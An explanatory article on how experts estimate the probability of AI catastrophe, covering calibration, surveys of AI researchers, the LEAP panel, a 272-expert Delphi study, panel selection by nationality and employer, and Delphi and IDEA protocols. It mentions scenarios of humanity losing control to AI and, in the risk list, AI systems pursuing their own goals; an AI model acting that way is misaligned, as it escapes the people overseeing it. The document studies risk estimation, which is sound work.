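# Structured expert elicitation of AI catastrophe risk across national expert pools

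## Why AI catastrophe risk is estimated by expert judgment

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities for quantities that nobody can measure directly, so that outsiders can check the result. Risk analysts use it where data are scarce, as they are for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Public guesses at that chance run from almost nothing to near certainty, and a government deciding whether to restrict AI development has no accident record to test them against.

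"Catastrophe" has no single meaning in this field. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who speak of AI "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. In the feared scenarios, broadly, people either turn a very capable AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

### No record to count

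Most risk figures start from a count of past events. An insurer pricing a driver's policy looks at past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains that this method fails for extinction by AI because it has never happened. Forecasters have proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but these give no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of one.

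Counting the deaths AI has already caused does not help either. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology, while the worry is about systems that do not exist yet.

Theory can sometimes substitute for a count of past events. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this case with AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government rather than physics. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of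 Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add a reason specific to AI. Developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to deduce how it will behave. Analysts therefore have to ask specialists how likely a given event is.

### Degrees of belief, ranges and calibration

The specialists answer with subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly a person believes a statement, given what that person knows. They don't require repeated trials, so they can apply to a single event such as a landing on Mars before 2050. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) argues that one-off events can have probabilities, which some people deny. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander, but they object to the use of such numbers in policy.

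A subjective probability must still follow the rules of probability. When new evidence arrives, an expert should update it using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the statement is true to how likely it is if the statement is false. For example, an expert who gives 10% to the claim that a model can help build a weapon has odds of 1 to 9. A test result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

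A probability for a yes-or-no event differs from a range for an unknown quantity. Asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will kill at least 1,000 people by the end of 2030, an expert can give one number, say 4%. Asked how much AI-enabled fraud will cost the world in 2030, the same expert can give three: a 5th percentile of $20 billion, a 50th of $60 billion and a 95th of $300 billion. This expert sees a 5% chance that the true cost will fall below $20 billion, an even chance that it will fall below $60 billion, and a 5% chance that it will exceed $300 billion. The distance between the outer figures shows how unsure the expert is. (Studies also use "percentile" for the spread of answers across a panel. The 25th percentile of a panel is the answer that a quarter of its members fell below, which measures disagreement between people and not any one person's doubt.)

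The 4% has no such range, so it can hide a good deal of uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks the reader to imagine a die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star, but they guarantee only one star among the six faces and allow as many as four. The uncertainty about the roll comes from both chance and ignorance of the hidden faces, and Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk.

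Lohn therefore splits an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is then C/(C+N). In one study he cites, a group of skeptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001, and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25. The two groups could both have a C of 0.0005 if the skeptics had an N of 0.4995 and ignorance of 0.5, while the concerned group had an N of 0.0015 and ignorance of 0.998. They would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

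How much to trust an expert's estimates depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose an expert answers "20%" to 50 different questions. If 10 of the 50 events happen, the expert is well calibrated at that level; if 25 happen, the expert's "20%" corresponds to an actual frequency of 50%. Ranges can be checked the same way. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value 90% of the time, so an expert who gives such ranges for 40 quantities should capture about 36 of the true values. An expert who captures only 22 is giving ranges that are far too narrow. These checks require questions with known answers, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty in assessing estimates of AI catastrophe risk.

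### Four kinds of estimate

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right about this belief and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduced the posts the next morning, and Hubinger's estimate spread worldwide.

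Hubinger's figure was one person's public guess. He gave no range or derivation, and nobody had selected him to answer a defined question. Press coverage also changed the guess. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) kept his qualification that current models pose little risk and that the worry is future systems able to improve themselves, but its headline dropped "more than" before "10%". The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* presented the warning as his company's belief. Hubinger had written "we" about the general fear, but he gave the figure as his own.

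In an opinion survey, researchers ask many people the same question, usually once and separately, and report the median answer. This reflects the general mood of a profession better than any one person's opinion can. But the people who care most may be the most likely to reply, and respondents don't have to give reasons or show any skill at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the problem of non-response in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, and think policymakers should ignore bare survey averages.

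Organizers of a forecasting tournament set precise questions with deadlines and reward accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI specialists and superforecasters (generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) spent months trying to change each other's minds and mostly failed. Nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This keeps participants careful, but it cannot show whether the whole group is wrong.

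Structured elicitation borrows from forecasting tournaments and overlaps with them. The two differ mainly in who answers and for whom. In an elicitation, analysts working for a decision-maker recruit a panel of experts using written criteria, define each quantity, question the experts under a set protocol and combine the answers by a stated rule. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal protocols such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. They also recommend calibration training and panels diverse enough for individual biases to average out.

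### The case against putting a number on it

Hubinger's post drew several objections to giving such probabilities at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that anyone who states a probability claims to have expertise and evidence, and that nobody has either in this case because no one has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign." Some people who give these estimates say much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently gave an estimate of 10% to 20% and told CNN, Scribner reports, that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess.

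Among AI researchers, "20%" may mean little more than "unlikely but far from impossible." Valentine (2026) observes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most people, by contrast, encounter probabilities in rain forecasts and surgery odds, so they assume an expert's number came from a well-understood method. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted to guessing would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

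Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that skill at this kind of forecast is untestable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting the error would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. These numbers are so high largely because an even spread puts only one question in a hundred below 1%, where the two forecasters differ. Detecting the error would take fewer forecasts if all the questions were about rare events. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events would, if right, have only a 5% chance of seeing none of them happen. But the questions would have to resolve, and skill on them might not carry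 over to forecasting extinction.

They also object on political grounds. A state that limits what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% does not provide that.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safety rule costs K and would remove a fraction r of the risk p of a loss L. On a plain cost-benefit view, the rule is worth having if the expected loss it prevents, p × r × L, exceeds K, which means p must exceed K/(rL). For a rule that costs $50 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, the threshold is 1%. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the rule is acting as though the risk were below 1%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026), who disclaims any expertise in the subject,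 reasons this way about research, arguing that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is dangerous to multiply a guessed probability by the number of people who could die. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% guess would support halting AI development, so the policy would rest on a made-up number. They prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. But someone has to set the limits of that range, and "negligible" is itself an estimate. They make a judgment of this kind themselves when they remark that 15% is about a thousand times too high to be called "techno-optimist."

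The critics have a strong case against numbers published without explanation, but a weaker one against a documented procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they ask forecasters to publish their process and the evidence they considered, and when they praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency. With a documented procedure, an outsider can examine who sat on a panel, exactly what the analysts asked, which reasons the experts gave and how the same experts did on questions with known answers. However, structuring the elicitation does not supply the missing evidence. Touzet and colleagues, who favor quantification, warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones.

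### Event, horizon and scenario

No procedure can make up for a badly specified question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades studying expert forecasts, found that many were too vague to be proved wrong. According to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*, Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline.

The Anthropic posts fail this test as a group. Coxon wrote of everyone dying by the end of the decade, Hubinger of the same event within ten years, and their colleague Samuel Marks of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wondered what could be similarly bad and complained that "AI" is too loose a term to name a hazard. By contrast, in a new project that Tetlock has joined, AI forecasters answer questions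 about fixed thresholds, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. Harford sees an advantage in the lower thresholds because people can observe small losses, which may provide some information about large ones.

The deadline in a risk estimate matters as much as the threshold. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030." If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The chance by then would be even lower if, as Hubinger believes, most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

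A scenario is the chain of events from hazard to harm. Touzet and colleagues follow a long-standing definition of risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences. In one of their examples, a company releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, attackers adapt it, defenders fail to detect the new method, and the intruders reach critical infrastructure. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, the result is 0.9%. Another expert could reach 0.9% with quite different values and so favor spending on a different defense.

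A scenario must also specify how people respond to the danger. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid. If everyone expects it to be deflected, they will put the chance of disaster close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, an expert who expects governments to regulate AI strictly will report a lower risk than one who assumes they will do nothing, even if the two agree about the technology.

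### Two panels, two numbers

Suppose two rival governments have done all this properly. Each convenes a national panel, meaning the experts questioned on behalf of one country. Both ask, in the same words, for the probability that AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population by 2050 if current policies continue. The median estimate is 6% in Country A's panel and 0.3% in Country B's.

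Officials in Country B notice that half of Country A's experts work for AI companies or safety institutes. They can cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people enter AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe it too. Officials in Country A notice that Country B's experts are mostly engineers employed by the state, whose superiors want the industry to grow. Each side suspects the other's experts of bias, and either or both could be right. Whether a catastrophe happens will become clear too late to help settle this, and neither government can tell from the two medians alone whether the experts disagree about AI or the governments chose different kinds of experts.

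## Choosing the experts by discipline, employer and nationality

Officials in Country A and Country B could begin to explain the gap between their medians by comparing how each side chose its experts. The expert pool is everyone who meets the organizers' stated definition of expertise. The sampling frame is the list of those the organizers can reach, and the panel is those who answer. A panel can misrepresent the pool if people with different views are missing from the list or less willing to reply. Three recent studies of AI experts used quite different sampling frames.

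### Writing to every author

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) defined an expert as anyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023 they received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. This is the AI Impacts survey that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized for non-response.

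When experts are chosen by their publications, nobody picks them for their opinions, and anyone with access to the papers can rebuild the list. But publication is an imperfect measure of expertise. The rule admits a student who co-wrote a single paper and excludes the head of security at an AI company who publishes nothing, most virologists and intelligence analysts, and any AI researcher who publishes only in Chinese. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape AI.

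A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who replied gave different answers, on average, from those the others would have given. The error equals the share of people who did not reply, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose the 15% who replied put a risk at 10% on average, and the other 85% would have put it at 4%. The average for the whole list would be 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.9%, so the survey would overstate it by 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 percentage points.

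The views of the 85% who did not reply are unknown, so Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. Industry staff were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as people on the list overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

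The team had tried to keep people from opting in because of their opinions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. (In some countries the payment service allowed only a donation to charity, so the inducement was not the same everywhere.)

Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, against 5% among those who had thought little. The question had three wordings, two with no deadline and one with a deadline of 100 years. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people preoccupied with the risk did not dominate the survey. But there is no matching figure for people who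 did not respond, so the sample may still lean somewhat toward those who had thought more about the subject.

### Setting a minimum and accepting volunteers

In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 people with expertise specifically in AI's harms for a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). To qualify, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant role (for example at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a think tank) or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team recruited participants through a database it had compiled, nominations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

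Saeri and colleagues could track only the people who were invited from databases or nominated by colleagues. Of these 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 participants came in through the form or the networks, which have no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the form.

This method can reach civil servants and corporate risk managers whom a list of authors would miss. But Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about it than experts in general. Referral can have a similar effect, since people often nominate colleagues who think as they do. The definition of expertise also skews the sample, though less obviously, because researchers who consider the harms of AI overblown have less reason to study them and so are less likely to qualify as experts on them.

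### Recruiting fixed groups

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now asks a standing panel for forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Narayanan, the critic of bare survey averages, and Tetlock are coauthors. The team wanted the prominent people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and fixed four groups in advance.

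| Group | Main sources of names | Names listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited authors; lead authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on technology and AI; a standing US panel; speakers and guests at US events | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading models; technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
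| Policy researchers | Staff of 62 think tanks or think-tank programs | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Members recruited by other routes, apparently mostly referral, bring the panel to 339. For referrals, Murphy and colleagues sensibly asked each respondent to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. They also reassigned members by current job, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry staff.

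The organizers give each fixed group a quarter of the total weight, which prevents the most numerous profession from dominating the others. But they also decide which groups exist. The LEAP panel has no group for biosecurity or cybersecurity, and its policy group comes from think tanks, not ministries. Searching for prominent people also favors those with many citations or a public role over equally knowledgeable people who have neither.

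Willingness to join varied with people's backgrounds here too. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. (The team defined such ties broadly, and counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.)

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a method from opinion polling. The analyst first weights each answer by the target share of the respondent's group divided by its actual share. Lab staff, with a target share of 18% and an actual share of 8%, get a weight of 18/8 = 2.25, and everyone else gets 82/92, or about 0.89. The analyst then makes the same adjustment for the next trait. This moves the first trait's shares slightly off target, so the analyst repeats the adjustments until the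 shares for all traits are close to their targets.

Raking barely changed the results, which suggests that imbalances in the recorded traits did not distort them much. But raking assumes that the few lab employees who joined think like the many who did not. If companies discourage their most worried staff from taking part, a weight of 2.25 only amplifies the answers of the less worried.

### Which disciplines know what

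Computer scientists have long dominated surveys of this kind. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. Of the 170 respondents who gave their background, 107 named computer science, 20 named philosophy, and 3 named biology, physiology or neuroscience.

Expertise in computer science covers only some of the steps from hazard to harm. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a pathogen. A machine learning researcher can judge when a model will be able to give correct laboratory advice, and a safety researcher knows how easily users get past its refusals. Neither is likely to know whether that advice would be enough, or whether the group would still fail because it lacked skill and equipment, but a biosecurity specialist might. For an attack on a power grid, the panel would need a cybersecurity specialist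 instead.

Two other professions, risk analysis and forecasting, contribute methods. Risk analysts can break a scenario into steps without counting the same danger twice. Forecasters are practiced at turning a vague sense of likelihood into a number, but they depend on others for the technical facts.

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that too few people understand both AI development and a particular area of risk, that experts are scarce in general, and that eliciting their views is expensive. Some were interested in replacing human experts with AI systems, despite worries that this new approach is unproven. *Open Problems* cites research that found such systems inconsistent across models and biased toward contexts well represented in their training data. This bias would be a problem if an AI system replaced a national panel.

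A more practical approach is to divide the question by discipline. Suppose the machine learning specialists on a panel give a 40% chance that widely available models will offer reliable advice on making a pathogen by 2035. The biosecurity specialists give a 2% chance that, if this happens, some group will use that advice to kill at least a million people by 2040. The chance of both happening is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8%. Multiplying the estimates only works if both groups have the same model in mind, so the analysts must define "reliable advice" before anyone answers.

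Saeri and colleagues partly matched experts to risks. From a list of 24 risks, each participant rated only those on which they claimed relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. But participants judged their own competence, and their ratings covered the entire chain from technology to harm. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists may be especially worried about their own specialty.

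### Employees of AI companies and governments

The people who know most about advanced AI systems often work for the companies that build them. They see models before release, as well as unpublished test results and near misses. Government staff may see intelligence about who is trying to misuse the technology. An elicitation that excluded both groups would depend on whatever their employers chose to publish. It would also widen an existing gap in industry participation, since industry staff were already less willing than others to answer the survey by Grace and colleagues or to join LEAP.

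One objection to including AI company employees is that they have a stake in the answer. Many own shares that could lose value if a government restricted AI. It is hard to say which way this biases them. An employee might give a low figure to ward off regulation, or a high one because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Others give high figures because worry about AI led them to the job. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the conflict by adjusting every company answer in the same direction. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for AI-caused extinction or a comparable loss of human power among both industry and academic respondents, but this is weak evidence of impartiality because so many industry staff did not reply.

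Officials may face penalties for giving an estimate that contradicts their ministry's policy. If the reasons for an estimate are classified, the rest of the panel cannot examine them.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panelists may work for organizations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and they rely on anonymity and averaging to limit the effect. Anonymity does help people depart from their employer's position. But averaging cancels biases only when they point in different directions, and readers cannot check whether they do without knowing which answers came from company staff. The paper gives affiliations for its 188 authors, many of whom sat on the panel, but about 40 are listed only as "Independent," and an independent consultant can have AI companies as clients. Publishing separate, anonymous results for each type of employer would be more useful.

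Some LEAP members skip questions on which they have inside information. This protects their employers' secrets and keeps the contest fair, but the panel loses its best-informed answers. Organizers could instead have insiders answer the panel's factual questions and leave the probabilities to people with less at stake. That works only for facts the insiders are free to share. If they can't share the relevant facts, organizers can let them give estimates and report the panel's median with and without those estimates.

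A study's funding can also create conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that also supports AI safety research, helped pay for both the author survey and LEAP. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence data collection or analysis. Nothing suggests that the money changed anyone's estimate, but a government that disliked the results would probably still mention the funding.

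### Deciding who counts as whose expert

A researcher born in China who trained in the United States and works in London for an American company could belong on the Chinese, British or American panel, depending on the criterion. The table lists this invented case with two others.

| Researcher | Citizenship | Residence | First degree | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in China, trained in the US, works in London for an American company | China, unless she has changed it | Britain | US | US |
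| Indian citizen, studied in Delhi, works in Bengaluru for an American company | India | India | India | US |
| Citizen of Canada and Iran, studied in Tehran, teaches in Toronto | Canada or Iran | Canada | Iran | Canada |

Citizenship is easy to verify, usually with a passport. But a Chinese panel chosen by citizenship could include people who have not worked in China for twenty years and know little about its laboratories. Some would also have relatives there and reason to be careful about what they say. Organizers also need a rule for assigning dual citizens to a panel.

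**Residence** is a better indicator of a person's current colleagues and the laws they live under. Counting experts by residence favors countries that attract researchers over countries that educate them, and an American panel would include many Chinese and Indian citizens. Murphy and colleagues record where their panelists live and weight the answers toward 60% from North America, 23% from Europe, 14% from Asia and 3% from elsewhere. These targets come from their initial list of invitees, which drew partly on American institutions such as the standing panel of US economists. The weighting therefore preserves whatever geographical imbalance the list had.

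Grace and colleagues classified people by the region of their first degree. Of 1,609 respondents with a known region who forecast when machines would outperform people at every task, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia, 499 (31%) in Europe, 414 (26%) in North America and 72 (4%) elsewhere. These shares differ from LEAP's targets partly because the lists were different, but changing the criterion alone can turn a minority into the largest group. A first degree is convenient to record because it never changes, but it is a poor guide to what someone knows today or whom they answer to. A category as wide as "Asia" also doesn't distinguish a Chinese panel from an Indian or a Japanese one.

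Classifying people by **employer** better reflects their inside knowledge and financial interests. It would place the London researcher on the American panel, along with Google DeepMind's London staff, and the British panel would lose much of its expertise in advanced AI. Organizers would also have to decide whether a British subsidiary of an American company is British or American.

**Government nomination** avoids these puzzles, because a country's experts are whoever its government sends. A government can name people who appear on no public list, such as the staff of a state laboratory, and it has little basis to complain that its own panel is unrepresentative. But it can also choose people for the answers it expects and leave out its critics. Experts who do not want to represent a state may refuse to serve, and the researcher in London might end up on no panel.

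The choice of criterion can change a national median even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose Country B's government nominates 21 of its citizens, all engineers, who all answer 0.3%, and 30 other citizens work abroad and would all answer 4%. The median is 0.3% if the panel consists of the nominees and 4% if it includes all 51 citizens. Organizers can expose this effect by recording all five facts about each expert, committing to one criterion before anyone answers, and recalculating the median under the others.

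## The Delphi method and structured discussion

After choosing a panel, the organizers must decide how much its members may influence one another. Meeting as a group lets experts correct one another's mistakes, which they can't do if they answer alone, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most. The Delphi method is a compromise in which experts exchange answers and reasons without learning who gave them.

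Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application in 1963. Risk analysts in many fields now use the method, although a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

### One Delphi, round by round

Suppose analysts want to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack will leave ten million people without power for a week before 2035. They send seven experts the same briefing and definitions. Each expert answers alone and writes down their reasons. The answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, so the median is 5%.

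A facilitator then removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, including the arguments for the most extreme answers. The expert who answered 40% argued that many utilities run the same control software, so one flaw could expose them all. The expert who answered 1% argued that operators can usually restore power by hand within a day or two.

Each expert may now revise or keep their estimate. The second-round answers are 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 25%, with a median of 6%.

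The stopping rule determines whether there is a third round. Organizers can fix the number of rounds in advance, continue until the answers fall within a set distance of one another, or stop when a further round would barely change them. If these analysts had agreed to stop once the median moved by less than two points, they would stop here and report that estimates still ranged from 2% to 25%. A rule that required agreement would lead to more rounds, and some experts might change their answers just to finish.

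### Agreement without accuracy

Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study of 272 experts, credit the method with reducing conformity and status effects. Because answers are anonymous, an engineer in a state laboratory can contradict its director without either knowing, and experts can change position without publicly admitting a mistake. Anonymity offers less protection in a small national panel, where colleagues may recognize one another's arguments, and none if the government that employs the experts can see their individual answers.

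Written reasons can also resolve disagreements that arise because experts interpret the question differently. For example, one expert may have counted rolling blackouts as a loss of power while another did not. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, class such ambiguity as a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Most of what experts don't know about future AI will take years to learn, but organizers can remove this ambiguity by rewriting the question.

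Even when answers are anonymous, experts can still drift toward the group's answer simply because it is the group's. Suppose five experts estimate how many of 100 test networks an AI agent will break into. They answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, for a mean of 10, and the correct number is 1. If each expert moves halfway to the mean, the new answers are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20. The range halves from 28 to 14, so the panel looks much more united, but the mean is still 10 and the experts are still wrong by 9 on average.

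If every expert replaces an estimate *x* with (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*, where *m* is the panel's mean and *w* is the weight given to it, the spread is multiplied by 1 − *w* and the mean stays the same. A narrower spread therefore doesn't show by itself that the panel's answer has improved. The answer improves only if the experts who were most wrong move further than those who were nearly right. Good arguments can cause this, which is why the facilitator circulates reasons as well as numbers.

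### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi that does not require the panel to agree. SaferAI, the research organization that Touzet and several of her coauthors work for, adopted it for estimating AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group, then privately update them. The analysts combine the updated estimates with a formula, so experts who still disagree can keep their own estimates.

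The question format also differs in that experts give four answers for each quantity: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might give a range of 10% to 50% and a best guess of 25%, with 80% confidence in the range. The protocol's designers intended this format to reduce overconfidence, since experts must consider how far off they could be in both directions and choose a confidence level they can defend.

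Open discussion can clear up in minutes a misunderstanding that might persist through two rounds of written feedback. It also brings back some of the pressure that Delphi was meant to remove, because people can see who holds which view. Officials from two rival governments might say little in front of each other. The difference between the two methods is partly one of emphasis, however, because Delphi organizers can also report lasting disagreement, as they did in the largest recent Delphi on AI.

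### A Delphi of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their study in three online rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published it in June 2026. The 272 participants worked in 37 countries, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. In the later rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers and the anonymous comments, some of which appeared under a summary written by a language model. To save effort, the survey software filled in each person's previous answers. This kept people from dropping out of a very long questionnaire, but it also made keeping an answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged answer may reflect fatigue as well as conviction.

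The team used an existing list of 24 risks, from discriminatory decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The lack of transparency in AI systems had the most raters (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34).

For each risk they rated, participants distributed 100 points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Someone who put 60 points on "substantial," 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" gave catastrophe a 10% probability. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

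| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
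| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Participants did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organizations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

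Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The next table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals, which the team calculated by repeatedly resampling the panel's members.

| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
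| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. The intervals measure how much the mean might have varied with a different draw of similar experts, not how far such experts as a group might be from the truth.

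These numbers are very high, partly because of the threshold. A harm counts as catastrophic if it meets the description for any of the ten kinds, and those descriptions differ greatly in severity. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, while a million deaths would be among the worst disasters in modern history. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have pictured different harms for the same risk. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of these risks already cause more damage than that each year. As a result, no severity level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

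The comparison between scenarios is also imprecise. The team described the mitigations only briefly to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, so one expert may have imagined modest testing rules and another a strict licensing regime. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore doesn't estimate the effect of any specific policy.

### Why the 24 probabilities do not add up

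The chance of at least one catastrophe among the 18 risks rated at 10% or more depends on how the risks are related. Their probabilities can't simply be added, because the total would be at least 180%. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every catastrophe in the other categories also counted as one under dangerous capabilities, it would be only 21.5%, the probability for dangerous capabilities alone.

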